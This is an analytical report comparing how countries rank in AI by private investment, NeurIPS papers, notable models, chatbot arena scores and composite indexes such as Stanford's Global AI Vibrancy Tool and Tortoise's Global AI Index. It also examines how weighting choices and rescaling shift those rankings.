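Some companies that publish few papers do excellent research. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together released 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and building those models required solving hard research problems. Yet all the AI unicorns combined wrote about one in a thousand AI papers.

Paper counts also miss what researchers did before they joined a company. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, the first and last authors on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, but the paper still counts for OpenAI. Companies recruit many of the strongest academics too. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a model of who leaves universities for industry, based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers with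 average citations ten years into theirs. If these people publish less after moving, their country's paper count falls even though they still work there, perhaps with much better computers.

A company can also resume publishing at any time. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 mathematics papers written by AI, a third as many as the preprint found for all 317 companies since 1998. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned that such releases could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. Mathematicians can check the proofs without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, so the papers are good evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but they contain very little about the AI research behind those systems.

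None of this applies to a company that has neither papers nor a model of its own that outsiders can test. Most unicorns with no papers are probably in that position, most likely because they do little research and sell products built on other people's research. A few may be doing important work in secret, but counting papers won't identify them.

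## Do investment, papers and AI systems rank countries alike?

A company's valuation is a poor guide to its research. Investment and research are also only loosely related across whole countries, even though one secretive startup matters less at that scale. The United States and China lead on every measure, but below them a country's rank by investment is almost unrelated to its rank by papers.

### Ten countries on four measures

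Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from the data company Quid. The figures cover money that venture capital funds and other private investors put into AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude acquisitions, share sales to the public and spending from companies' own profits. Spending from profits is a large omission, since Google alone reported over $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, equal to more than half of all private AI investment in the United States that year.

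The paper counts come from The Economist, which counted first authors at NeurIPS 2025 by the country where they work. Its figures add up to 5,763, so they evidently cover the smaller tracks as well as the main one. Hong Kong has no separate entry, so China's figure must include it. The last two columns come from Stanford HAI, which lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the most cited papers and one notable model.

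| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) | Rank | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Rank | Papers in the 100 most cited of 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1 | 31.4% | 2 | 46 | 50 |
| China | 12.4 | 2 | 37.3% | 1 | 41 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 3 | 4.0% | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| France | 4.4 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | – | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 5 | 2.4% | 7 | 5 | 1 |
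| India | 4.1 | 6 | 0.5% | 10 | 4 | – |
| Germany | 3.9 | 7 | 3.6% | 5 | 8 | – |
| Israel | 3.6 | 8 | 1.3% | 9 | – | – |
| Singapore | 1.82 | 9 | 2.7% | 6 | 6 | – |
| South Korea | 1.78 | 10 | 4.2% | 3 | – | 5 |

Stanford HAI's charts show only selected countries, so a dash marks a missing figure, which may be zero. Germany almost certainly had no notable models, since Europe's only two came from the UK and France.

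The United States received 83% of the world's $344.7 billion in AI investment in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March nearly equalled the total for the other nine countries in the ranking ($42 billion), and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September exceeded China's total for the year. Less than $0.8 billion separates France in fourth place from Israel in eighth, so a single large deal can move a country several places.

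### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. For *n* countries, each with a difference *d* between its two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit these data because American investment is 23 times that of the next-highest country and would dominate a correlation based on dollar amounts.

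The rankings of the ten countries by investment and by NeurIPS papers have a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.38. The United States, China, the UK and Israel each differ by one place between the two rankings, so their squared differences add up to 4. Canada and Germany differ by two places (8 together), Singapore by three (9), and France and India by four (32 together). South Korea is tenth by investment and third by papers, which adds 49. The squared differences total 102, so ρ = 1 − 612/990.

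The comparison of papers and models covers only the six countries with a known number of models, three of which tie with one model each. Tied countries share the average of their ranks, which makes the short formula for rank correlation slightly inaccurate, so the figures for models below use the ordinary correlation of the ranks.

| Rankings compared | Countries | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and papers | 10 | 0.38 |
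| Without the United States and China | 8 | −0.19 |
| Without South Korea | 9 | 0.62 |
| Papers and notable models, known figures only | 6 | 0.88 |
| Papers and notable models, counting gaps as zero | 10 | 0.77 |
| Without the United States and China | 8 | 0.55 |

The positive correlation between investment and papers comes entirely from the United States and China. Among the other eight countries, those with more investment have, if anything, slightly fewer papers. Other measures of investment give similar results. Ranking countries by the number of newly funded AI companies also gives a correlation of 0.38. Total investment since 2013 gives 0.48 with all ten countries and exactly zero without the top two.

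Rankings by papers agree better with rankings by models, but the evidence is weaker than the rank correlation of 0.88 suggests. Among the four countries other than the United States and China, South Korea ranks first by both papers and models, and the other three tie on models. The same country would lead both rankings by chance one time in four.

Ten countries are too few to show much. Two unrelated rankings of ten would have a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.38 more than a quarter of the time, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 0.65. The ten are also not a random sample, since they are countries that already come up in discussions of AI. The calculation can still rule out a close match, because South Korea would not be last on one list and third on the other if investment and papers measured the same thing.

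The two measures based on papers agree much more closely. Seven of the ten countries have a figure for the 100 most cited papers, and their order matches the NeurIPS order except that the United States and China swap places. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, adds Hong Kong's 15 papers to China's 41, which puts China first with 56, as at NeurIPS, but this sum counts joint papers twice. South Korea also weakens the agreement, because it is third at NeurIPS but absent from the chart of the most cited papers.

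### Money that the investment figures miss

South Korea's low rank for investment is misleading. LG AI Research, which made four of the country's five notable models of 2025, is part of the LG conglomerate and doesn't need venture capital. South Korea also received more AI patents per person in 2024 than any other country, with 14.3 per 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States.

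Established companies matter in China too. Alibaba made 11 of the country's 30 notable models, and ByteDance, Baidu and Ant Group made five more between them, so roughly half came from businesses that could pay for research out of revenue. The contrast between investment and model output is sharpest for generative AI, which includes language models. American companies received $163.6 billion of private investment in it in 2025, about 110 times the $1.5 billion that Chinese companies received. American organisations released 1.7 times as many notable models as Chinese ones.

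Chinese state guidance funds, which are meant both to earn a return and to serve government priorities, also put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid records for China from 2013 to 2025. The two together equal about 42% of American private investment from 2013 to 2025, compared with 17% for Chinese private investment alone. The periods don't match, and a dollar from a state fund may buy less if officials choose companies for political reasons, but the 23-fold gap clearly overstates the difference in resources. Adding American government money would not restore that gap, since federal AI contracts and grants came to only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

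Much of what a state spends on research doesn't go to startups. Government institutions wrote 25.1% of China's AI publications in 2024, and universities wrote most of the rest. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American systems, and Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* points out that the team that built it was educated entirely in China. Tables of AI investment don't include the cost of that education.

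### Capital markets and small countries

Investment depends heavily on how much capital is available. An American startup can approach dozens of very large funds and later sell shares on a deep stock market. A founder in Paris or Seoul with equally good research has fewer large funds to approach and a shallower stock market, and will probably raise less or move. The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025, compared with 172 in the UK and 161 in China. These numbers reflect the size of a country's venture capital industry at least as much as the quality of its research.

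France shows how much one company can affect a country's investment rank. Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models, announced that it had raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in 2025, according to the OECD. If Quid counted the whole sum, it made up nearly half of France's total for the year, and without it France would have ranked eighth of the ten countries by investment, the same as its rank by NeurIPS papers. Investors were paying for a European alternative to American models. One strong company can provide that even if its country doesn't publish a large number of papers and has only one notable model, as France did in 2025.

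Small countries look weak on any total, but some rank high per person. Switzerland has 110.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people and Singapore 109.5, the highest figures in data that omit China. The United States has 64.8. Singapore had about 26 first-author papers per million people at NeurIPS 2025 and Switzerland 14, compared with five in the United States and between one and two in China.

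Singapore's mismatch is smaller than its ninth place in investment suggests. Its investment comes to about $300 per person, below the United States ($840) and Israel ($360) but well above the UK ($85). Switzerland is a clearer mismatch. It had more NeurIPS papers than France, with 129 first authors, but has attracted only $4.7 billion of private AI investment since 2013, less than a third of the French total. This may be partly because American companies employ many researchers in Zurich, whose work doesn't depend on Swiss startups.

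India, by contrast, is sixth by investment and fourth by newly funded companies but last by NeurIPS papers, with 28 first authors out of 5,763, the same number as the United Arab Emirates. Its universities publish mostly at other venues, and its startups can serve a huge home market with models built by others.

### Computing power, delay and borders

A shortage of computing power limits the development of AI models more than the publication of papers. A doctoral student can do publishable work on a handful of GPUs, while a leading language model takes a data centre. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences and found that using more computing power did not guarantee a more influential paper. Of the papers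 involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth of their year by reported GPU capacity, the highest share of any country. The shares for Switzerland and Israel were below the 20% expected if GPU capacity were spread evenly across countries' papers. The figures cover only hardware that researchers chose to report, so they leave out the largest American systems, whose owners seldom describe them. They still suggest that a lack of GPUs does not much limit Chinese conference papers, though it may limit Chinese companies building frontier models.

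Investment also changes faster than a national research system, which develops over the years it takes to train a doctoral student. In 2025, private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States and 32% in China, so the US total went from about 12 times China's to about 23 times. Researchers had to submit their NeurIPS 2025 papers in the spring, before investors had handed over much of that money, let alone before anyone had spent it on computers.

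A company can read a foreign paper for free, so the country that pays for a discovery may not be the one that profits from it. Patent citations give some idea of how research crosses borders. American AI patents receive 51.9% of all citations from later AI patents, although the United States holds only 12.1% of the AI patents granted in 2024. American filings cite Chinese patents often, far more than Chinese filings cite American ones.

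People also move between countries. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that includes marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that 87% of a sample of Chinese-born authors who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. China's universities therefore contribute to American investment and American models, but rankings by location do not count this.

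### Does research come before startups?

If research leads to companies several years later, today's investment should match older papers better than recent ones. MUFG reprints The Economist's ranking of countries by first authors at NeurIPS 2016, which allows a rough test. The top ten, in order, were the United States, the UK, France, China, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Israel, Japan and Australia.

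The ten countries' ranking by older papers has a correlation of 0.88 with their private AI investment in 2025, with Switzerland placed last because it is missing from the investment chart. Their ranking by NeurIPS 2025 papers has a weaker correlation, 0.77. We would expect this difference if research came before investment. But using total investment since 2013 instead of 2025 investment, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.72, so the difference almost disappears.

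The correlation depends far more on which countries are included than on the year. Papers and investment in 2025 correlate at 0.77 for this group and at 0.38 for the ten in the table. The groups differ by only three countries, with Switzerland, Japan and Australia in one and South Korea, Singapore and India in the other. Rich countries with long-established universities may simply tend to have both papers and investors, whichever came first.

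Studies that follow cities or single universities give better evidence of cause. Gofman and Jin, for example, found that AI teaching helps students to launch AI startups. Evidence on companies' later success is less helpful. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026) models the revenue of 451 British AI companies but leaves out research by nearby universities, so it can't show whether that research matters. The number of employees accounted for about 75% of the model's explanatory power. Revenue per employee depended mostly on how specialised the company's AI work looked from the keywords on its website, while local qualifications, employment and population density explained a little more. The study also covers few small companies, because British law lets them leave revenue out of their published accounts.

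A country's current AI papers are a fair guide to the subjects it will work on next. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) maps how closely AI topics are related and places each country's output on the map. Countries specialise in different topics, and although knowledge spreads easily, their existing topics still tend to shape how their research develops. The study does not address whether anyone in a country will found a company or train a leading model.

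### Notable models as a check on papers

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, so these models seem to be an independent check. Universities made one alone and five with companies, and other organisations made two. A university can still appear often by contributing to joint projects. Tsinghua had a part in four models and the University of Illinois in three.

Epoch AI's list of notable models is not a fully independent check on paper counts, because its staff can include a model for high citation rates, which measure papers, as well as for advancing the state of the art or for historical significance. They also keep adding old and new models, so the 2025 figures, from a snapshot of 12 February 2026, will change. The selection criteria matter a lot for Europe. On a wider list that MUFG takes from Epoch AI's data, Europe and Central Asia have 666 models since 2018 and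 China has 849, whereas Europe had two notable models in 2025 and China had 30. The wider list covers eight years, so part of the difference may reflect a real decline in Europe's output relative to China's.

Counting models also rewards companies for releasing many of them, since one advance released as three models counts three times. OpenAI accounts for 19 of the 50 American models. Without it, the United States would have 31, one more than China. Excluding each country's largest contributor leaves 31 American models and 19 Chinese ones, so the American lead does not depend on OpenAI alone.

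Model credits use whole counting, so a country gets one full credit for each model introduced in a paper with an author affiliated there. Joint models are therefore counted more than once, but this inflates the 2025 figures very little, because the seven places on Stanford HAI's chart have a total of 89 credits and there were 95 models.

Undercounting is the bigger worry, especially for the UK. Google, including DeepMind, made 12 notable models in 2025, so under the stated rule one would expect the UK to share credit for many of them, but the UK's total is only one. Many of the Google models were probably announced without a paper giving each author's location, and were credited to the United States because Google is based there. If five more had counted for the UK as well, it would have had six and passed South Korea for third place. The UK's single model is weak evidence that British research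 has declined.

### Testing the systems themselves

Outside tests of AI systems avoid several of these problems. Testers give two models the same tasks and compare the results, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the makers publish, what reviewers thought of their papers or how many models they released. The Economist warns that NeurIPS may misrepresent the field because much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories, but outsiders can still test the models those laboratories sell.

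But published comparisons of test results need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7%. The Next Web (2026) gives the scores behind this figure (1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model) and contrasts the small gap with the 23-fold gap in investment.

The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing the models' abilities. The American model's 39-point lead means that voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead, and American and Chinese models had exchanged first place several times since early 2025. But Arena measures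 which answers people like, and two models can have similar scores while one is much better at long and difficult tasks. Both models are also out of date by now.

The contrast with investment is even weaker, because investors' money in 2025 paid for computers and staff that will shape later models. The Chinese investment total also leaves out state funding and the money Alibaba and ByteDance put in themselves.

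Even a perfect test of AI systems would not separate a country's research from its computers and data, and a country with no system cannot be tested. Switzerland had 129 first authors at NeurIPS 2025 and Israel had 76, but neither country appears on Stanford HAI's chart of notable models. Tests of the best American and Chinese models are more direct evidence of the two countries' research capability than any count of papers. Papers at leading conferences remain the better measure for ranking most other countries, because model tests are almost no use for that.

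## How do national AI indexes combine these measures, and how stable are their rankings?

No single measure works for every country, so several organisations combine many measures into one score, called a composite index. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indexes. Some, such as the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, measure how ready countries are to use AI. Two come closer to ranking overall strength: Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company.

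### How Stanford's tool works

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool's 2024 edition, which uses data for 2023, is calculated. That edition compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

The tool first rescales each indicator so that the highest country gets 100 and the lowest gets 0:

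score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and another of the eight pillars. Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their choices. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, policy and governance 4, and the other pillars 1 or 2. A low weight can reflect poor data. Education, for example, has a weight of 2 partly because its figures cover only courses taught in English. Three indicators have a weight of zero because too few countries had data, so 39 of the 42 affect the default ranking.

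Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the index gives its share of the final score.

| Indicator | Share of pillar | Pillar's share of index | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a national AI strategy | 38.5% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 21.6% | 17.1% | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 12.9% | 28.6% | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 15.9% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
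| Gender balance of AI workers | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| AI conference papers | 8.6% | 28.6% | 2.4% |

Internet speed counts as much toward the index's score as notable models and more than conference papers. Journal and conference papers and their citations together make up 11.8% of the score. The index therefore measures much more than research, as Fattorini and colleagues intended. They define "vibrancy" as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country.

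*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends the index's data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* counts 23 indicators in seven pillars, one of which merges education, workforce and diversity into "talent". Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the UK.

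Visitors to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* can change the weights with sliders. Someone interested only in research could set every other pillar's weight to zero.

### How weights decide ranks

Suppose country X scores 0.8 on research and 0.2 on investment, and country Y scores 0.3 and 0.6.

| Weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% research, 50% investment | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 40% research, 60% investment | 0.44 | 0.48 |

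Country X leads when the two measures have equal weight, and country Y leads when investment has 60% of the weight. They tie when investment has about 56%. The right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. If Y scored lower than X on both measures, it would rank below X whatever the weights. Weights therefore matter most when comparing countries with different strengths.

Countries' ranks in Stanford's 2023 results depend on which indicators are used. Besides the main ranking, Fattorini and colleagues publish an Innovation Index, which uses only indicators of research output and infrastructure. Japan was ninth in the main ranking but fourth for innovation. The UK was third in the main ranking but no higher than fifth for innovation, since the United States, China, India and Japan were all ahead of it.

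### Size, outliers and missing data

About 69% of the default weight in the 2024 edition goes to totals that tend to grow with a country's size, such as papers, patents, newly funded companies and supercomputers. Many of these totals overlap, so large countries benefit from their size several times. For example, a country that publishes more papers usually gets more citations too, and the tool counts both, separately for journals and conferences.

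Users can switch to figures per head, which gives a very different ranking. Luxembourg came first for 2023 with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Policy and governance raised Luxembourg's score considerably, probably because a few laws and parliamentary debates give a high rate per head in a country of fewer than 700,000 people. As with highly cited papers, totals are the better guide to research capability, while figures per head show how much a country focuses on AI for its size.

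When one country is far ahead, rescaling shrinks the differences among the others. Applying the 2024 formula to the 2025 private investment figures, with the lowest country at about zero, would give the United States a score of 100, China 4.3, the UK 2.1 and South Korea 0.6. The UK received more than three times as much investment as South Korea, but that would add only 0.05 points to its lead in the final score. Internet speeds differ far less between countries, so a modest advantage in speed can add more to a country's score than billions of dollars of investment.

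Growth in American investment also lowers other countries' scores. On the 2023 figures that Fattorini and colleagues used, $67.2 billion for the United States and $7.8 billion for China, China would score about 12 for investment. By 2025 China's investment had risen to $12.4 billion, but its score would have fallen to 4.3.

Logarithms reduce this problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores countries out of 10 for notable models, using log(count) ÷ log(663) × 10. A country with 26 models scores 5, compared with 0.4 under proportional scoring. The logarithm separates middle-ranking countries better, but it also gives a country with 663 models only twice the score of one with 26.

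Stanford's tool fills gaps in a country's data with the median of the other countries, which helps a weak country that reports nothing and hurts a strong one. Stanford normally includes a country only if at least 70% of its data is available. It made exceptions for six countries it considered strategically important, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, and advises caution about their results.

### How the United Arab Emirates came fifth

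The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came fifth in the 2024 edition with 22.72 points, ahead of France (22.54), South Korea (20.48) and Germany. Fattorini and colleagues attribute this mainly to the economy pillar. In 2023 the UAE was among the top three countries for money raised both by selling minority stakes in AI companies and in public share offerings. It also did well on net migration of AI workers, gender balance and internet speed, and produced a significant number of AI models.

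Leaving the models aside, those five indicators carry 13.8% of the weight, more than all the papers and citations. A few big deals can put a small country near the top for share offerings one year, and it may have none the next.

The UAE's research was weaker than fifth place suggests. Japan was fourth on the Innovation Index with 16.96, so the UAE can't have scored higher than that, which is less than a third of China's 53.08. On the main index, the UAE had 57% of China's score. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) notes the UAE's heavy investment in institutes such as its Technology Innovation Institute, so the country has a serious research programme. But the tool's default weights put the UAE above France and South Korea, which each had several times as many first authors at NeurIPS 2025.

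The scores were also close. The UAE led France by 0.18 points and would have ranked sixth if its internet speed score alone had been five points lower out of 100.

India placed fourth in the same edition despite its weak record at leading conferences. It was helped by ranking first in the world for citations to AI conference papers, an indicator that apparently covers conferences of every standard. That ranking was worth 2.9 points, about as much as India's lead over the UAE.

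### Did the UK rise or fall?

In the 2025 edition of its AI rankings, Stanford recalculated earlier years with its new method. Outlook Business and Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's global AI rankings* both report the recalculated positions for 2023, which differ from those Stanford had published a year earlier.

| | 2023, as published in 2024 | 2023, as recalculated in 2025 | 2024, as published in 2025 |
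|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3rd | 6th | 5th |
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |

Under the new method, the UK rose one place between 2023 and 2024 and India rose four. In the rankings as originally published, the UK fell two places and India rose one. Revised data may explain some of the difference, but the cut from 42 indicators to 23 probably explains more. Either way, recalculation lowered both countries' 2023 ranks by three places, though nothing had changed in either country.

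Fattorini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that small changes in weights could significantly affect the ranks of countries in the middle, and that an unusual value could distort a single year's results. They planned to add three- or five-year averages, which should make the ranking steadier.

### The Tortoise index

The Global AI Index has three pillars: implementation (talent, infrastructure and operating environment), innovation (research and development) and investment (commercial ecosystem and government strategy). The 2025 edition, which Tortoise Media published with The Observer, ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources, according to Taiwan News. The 2024 edition ranked 83 countries and, according to lovemoney's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked*, used 122 indicators.

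The weights in Tortoise's Global AI Index come from judgement, as Stanford's do. In a 2020 interview, *On the Global AI Index*, its creator, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, said that her team decided how important each part was through consultations with advisory boards and Tortoise's public discussions. She also said that the number of researchers in top-rated journals significantly affects the rankings. That indicator would miss much AI research. Fattorini and colleagues list the underlying data as not publicly available, so outsiders can't fully recalculate a country's rank.

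The two indexes agree on the top two countries but differ on several others.

| Country | Stanford, 2024 edition | Stanford, 2025 edition | Tortoise, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UK | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 17 or lower |
| UAE | 5 | 6 or lower | 10 |
| France | 6 | 6 or lower | 6 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Singapore | 10 | 6 or lower | 3 |

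India's and Singapore's rankings differ most between the two indexes, and the countries' sizes are a likely reason. According to Security Informed, Tortoise combines totals ("scale") with figures relative to population and the economy ("intensity"). Stanford's 2024 edition puts most of its weight on totals. Comland, a Slovenian company, says in its summary, *Global AI Index 2025*, that Singapore stands out for its intensity. Dividing by population puts India, with 1.4 billion people, at a great disadvantage.

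A Chinese government institute and Peking University also publish a yearly index, which covers 46 countries and 41 indicators. Its 2026 edition gives the United States 78.44 and China 60.49 (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). Compared with Stanford's index, the American score is almost the same, but China's is 24 points higher. The institute finds that the gap between the two countries has narrowed for two years running, from 22 points to 18, whereas Stanford HAI said in 2024 that the United States was "quickly pulling away".

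The indexes may disagree partly because they treat investment differently. In the Chinese index, the UK's score for AI venture investment rose by nearly 35 points in a year. That couldn't happen if the scores were proportional to the American total, since British private investment was only about 2% of American investment in 2025. The institute must therefore rescale the investment figures in a way that shrinks the American lead, perhaps with logarithms or by dividing by GDP.

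The United States can lose first place when an index defines AI strength more broadly. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks China first and the United States tenth. It accepts that the United States dominates in advanced models and computing power, but it ranks countries by how well they turn AI into economic output and control the infrastructure, so its ranking has little bearing on research.

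### Testing a ranking

The standard guidance is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's research centre published in 2008. According to Fattorini and colleagues' summary, anyone building an index should have a coherent theory of what it measures, choose and transform the data carefully, and check that the results are robust. An earlier European Commission report discusses what can go wrong in choosing, rescaling, weighting and adding up the indicators.

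Fattorini and colleagues say they followed this advice, including robustness checks. But they leave an important check of how the ranking changes with different ways of filling gaps as a possible feature for a future version.

In one published test, NIPFP, a research institute under India's Ministry of Finance, checked how much the ranking in its AI index depends on the weights. The index gives equal weight to three parts and uses logarithms for patents and investment. NIPFP recalculated the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives them from how the parts vary together, and got nearly the same ranking, with a correlation above 0.99. But the new weights were also almost equal, so the test doesn't show how the ranking would change if investment had most of the weight or if the index used other indicators.

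*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries on responsible AI rather than research, gives a range beside each rank. The UK is seventh (range 6 to 11), Latvia is ninth (8 to 23) and India is 46th (37 to 55). Similar ranges would help readers of Stanford's ranking. They would probably be narrow for the United States and China and wide for the countries below them.

### How governments use the rankings

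Governments often quote a rank without the figures behind it. The UK's *AI for Science Strategy*, for example, cites the country's fourth place for research quality. A rank doesn't show how far a country is from the others. The UK was also fourth by first authors at NeurIPS 2025, just behind South Korea and very far behind the United States.

Some indexes exist mainly for governments, such as the one the OECD (2026) released in February 2026 to measure national AI capabilities and track how well countries follow its recommendation on AI. OECD's *AI Index*, a page on the project's aims, calls for figures that are easy to understand and a method that governments have endorsed. The index has five parts, including research and development. It covers 38 countries but not China, so its rankings are not worldwide.

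*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) compares each of a country's five scores in the OECD data with the median for that part, without adding the parts together. This shows where the country is strong or weak, which is more useful for planning than a single rank, because a government that learns it is sixth overall still has to find out whether it lacks researchers or computers.

There is a reasonable case for the indexes. Few ministers have time to compare 42 tables, and a summary at least makes them look beyond the one measure on which their country does best. Stanford also uses public data and lets critics change the weights, unlike newspapers that quote a single figure. Nestor Maslej, who managed Stanford's AI Index, said the tool could ground arguments about who leads in AI "in fact", and his colleague Vanessa Parli hoped it would encourage countries to collect better data. Despite their different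 methods, the indexes from Stanford, Tortoise and the Chinese institute all rank the United States first and China second.

Rankings can also prompt governments to act, though not always in ways that help research. Under Stanford's 2024 formula, a country without a national AI strategy could gain 4.4 points by publishing one. That equals the gap between France in sixth place and Singapore in tenth. Training more doctoral students would do far more for the country's research but would take years to affect its score.
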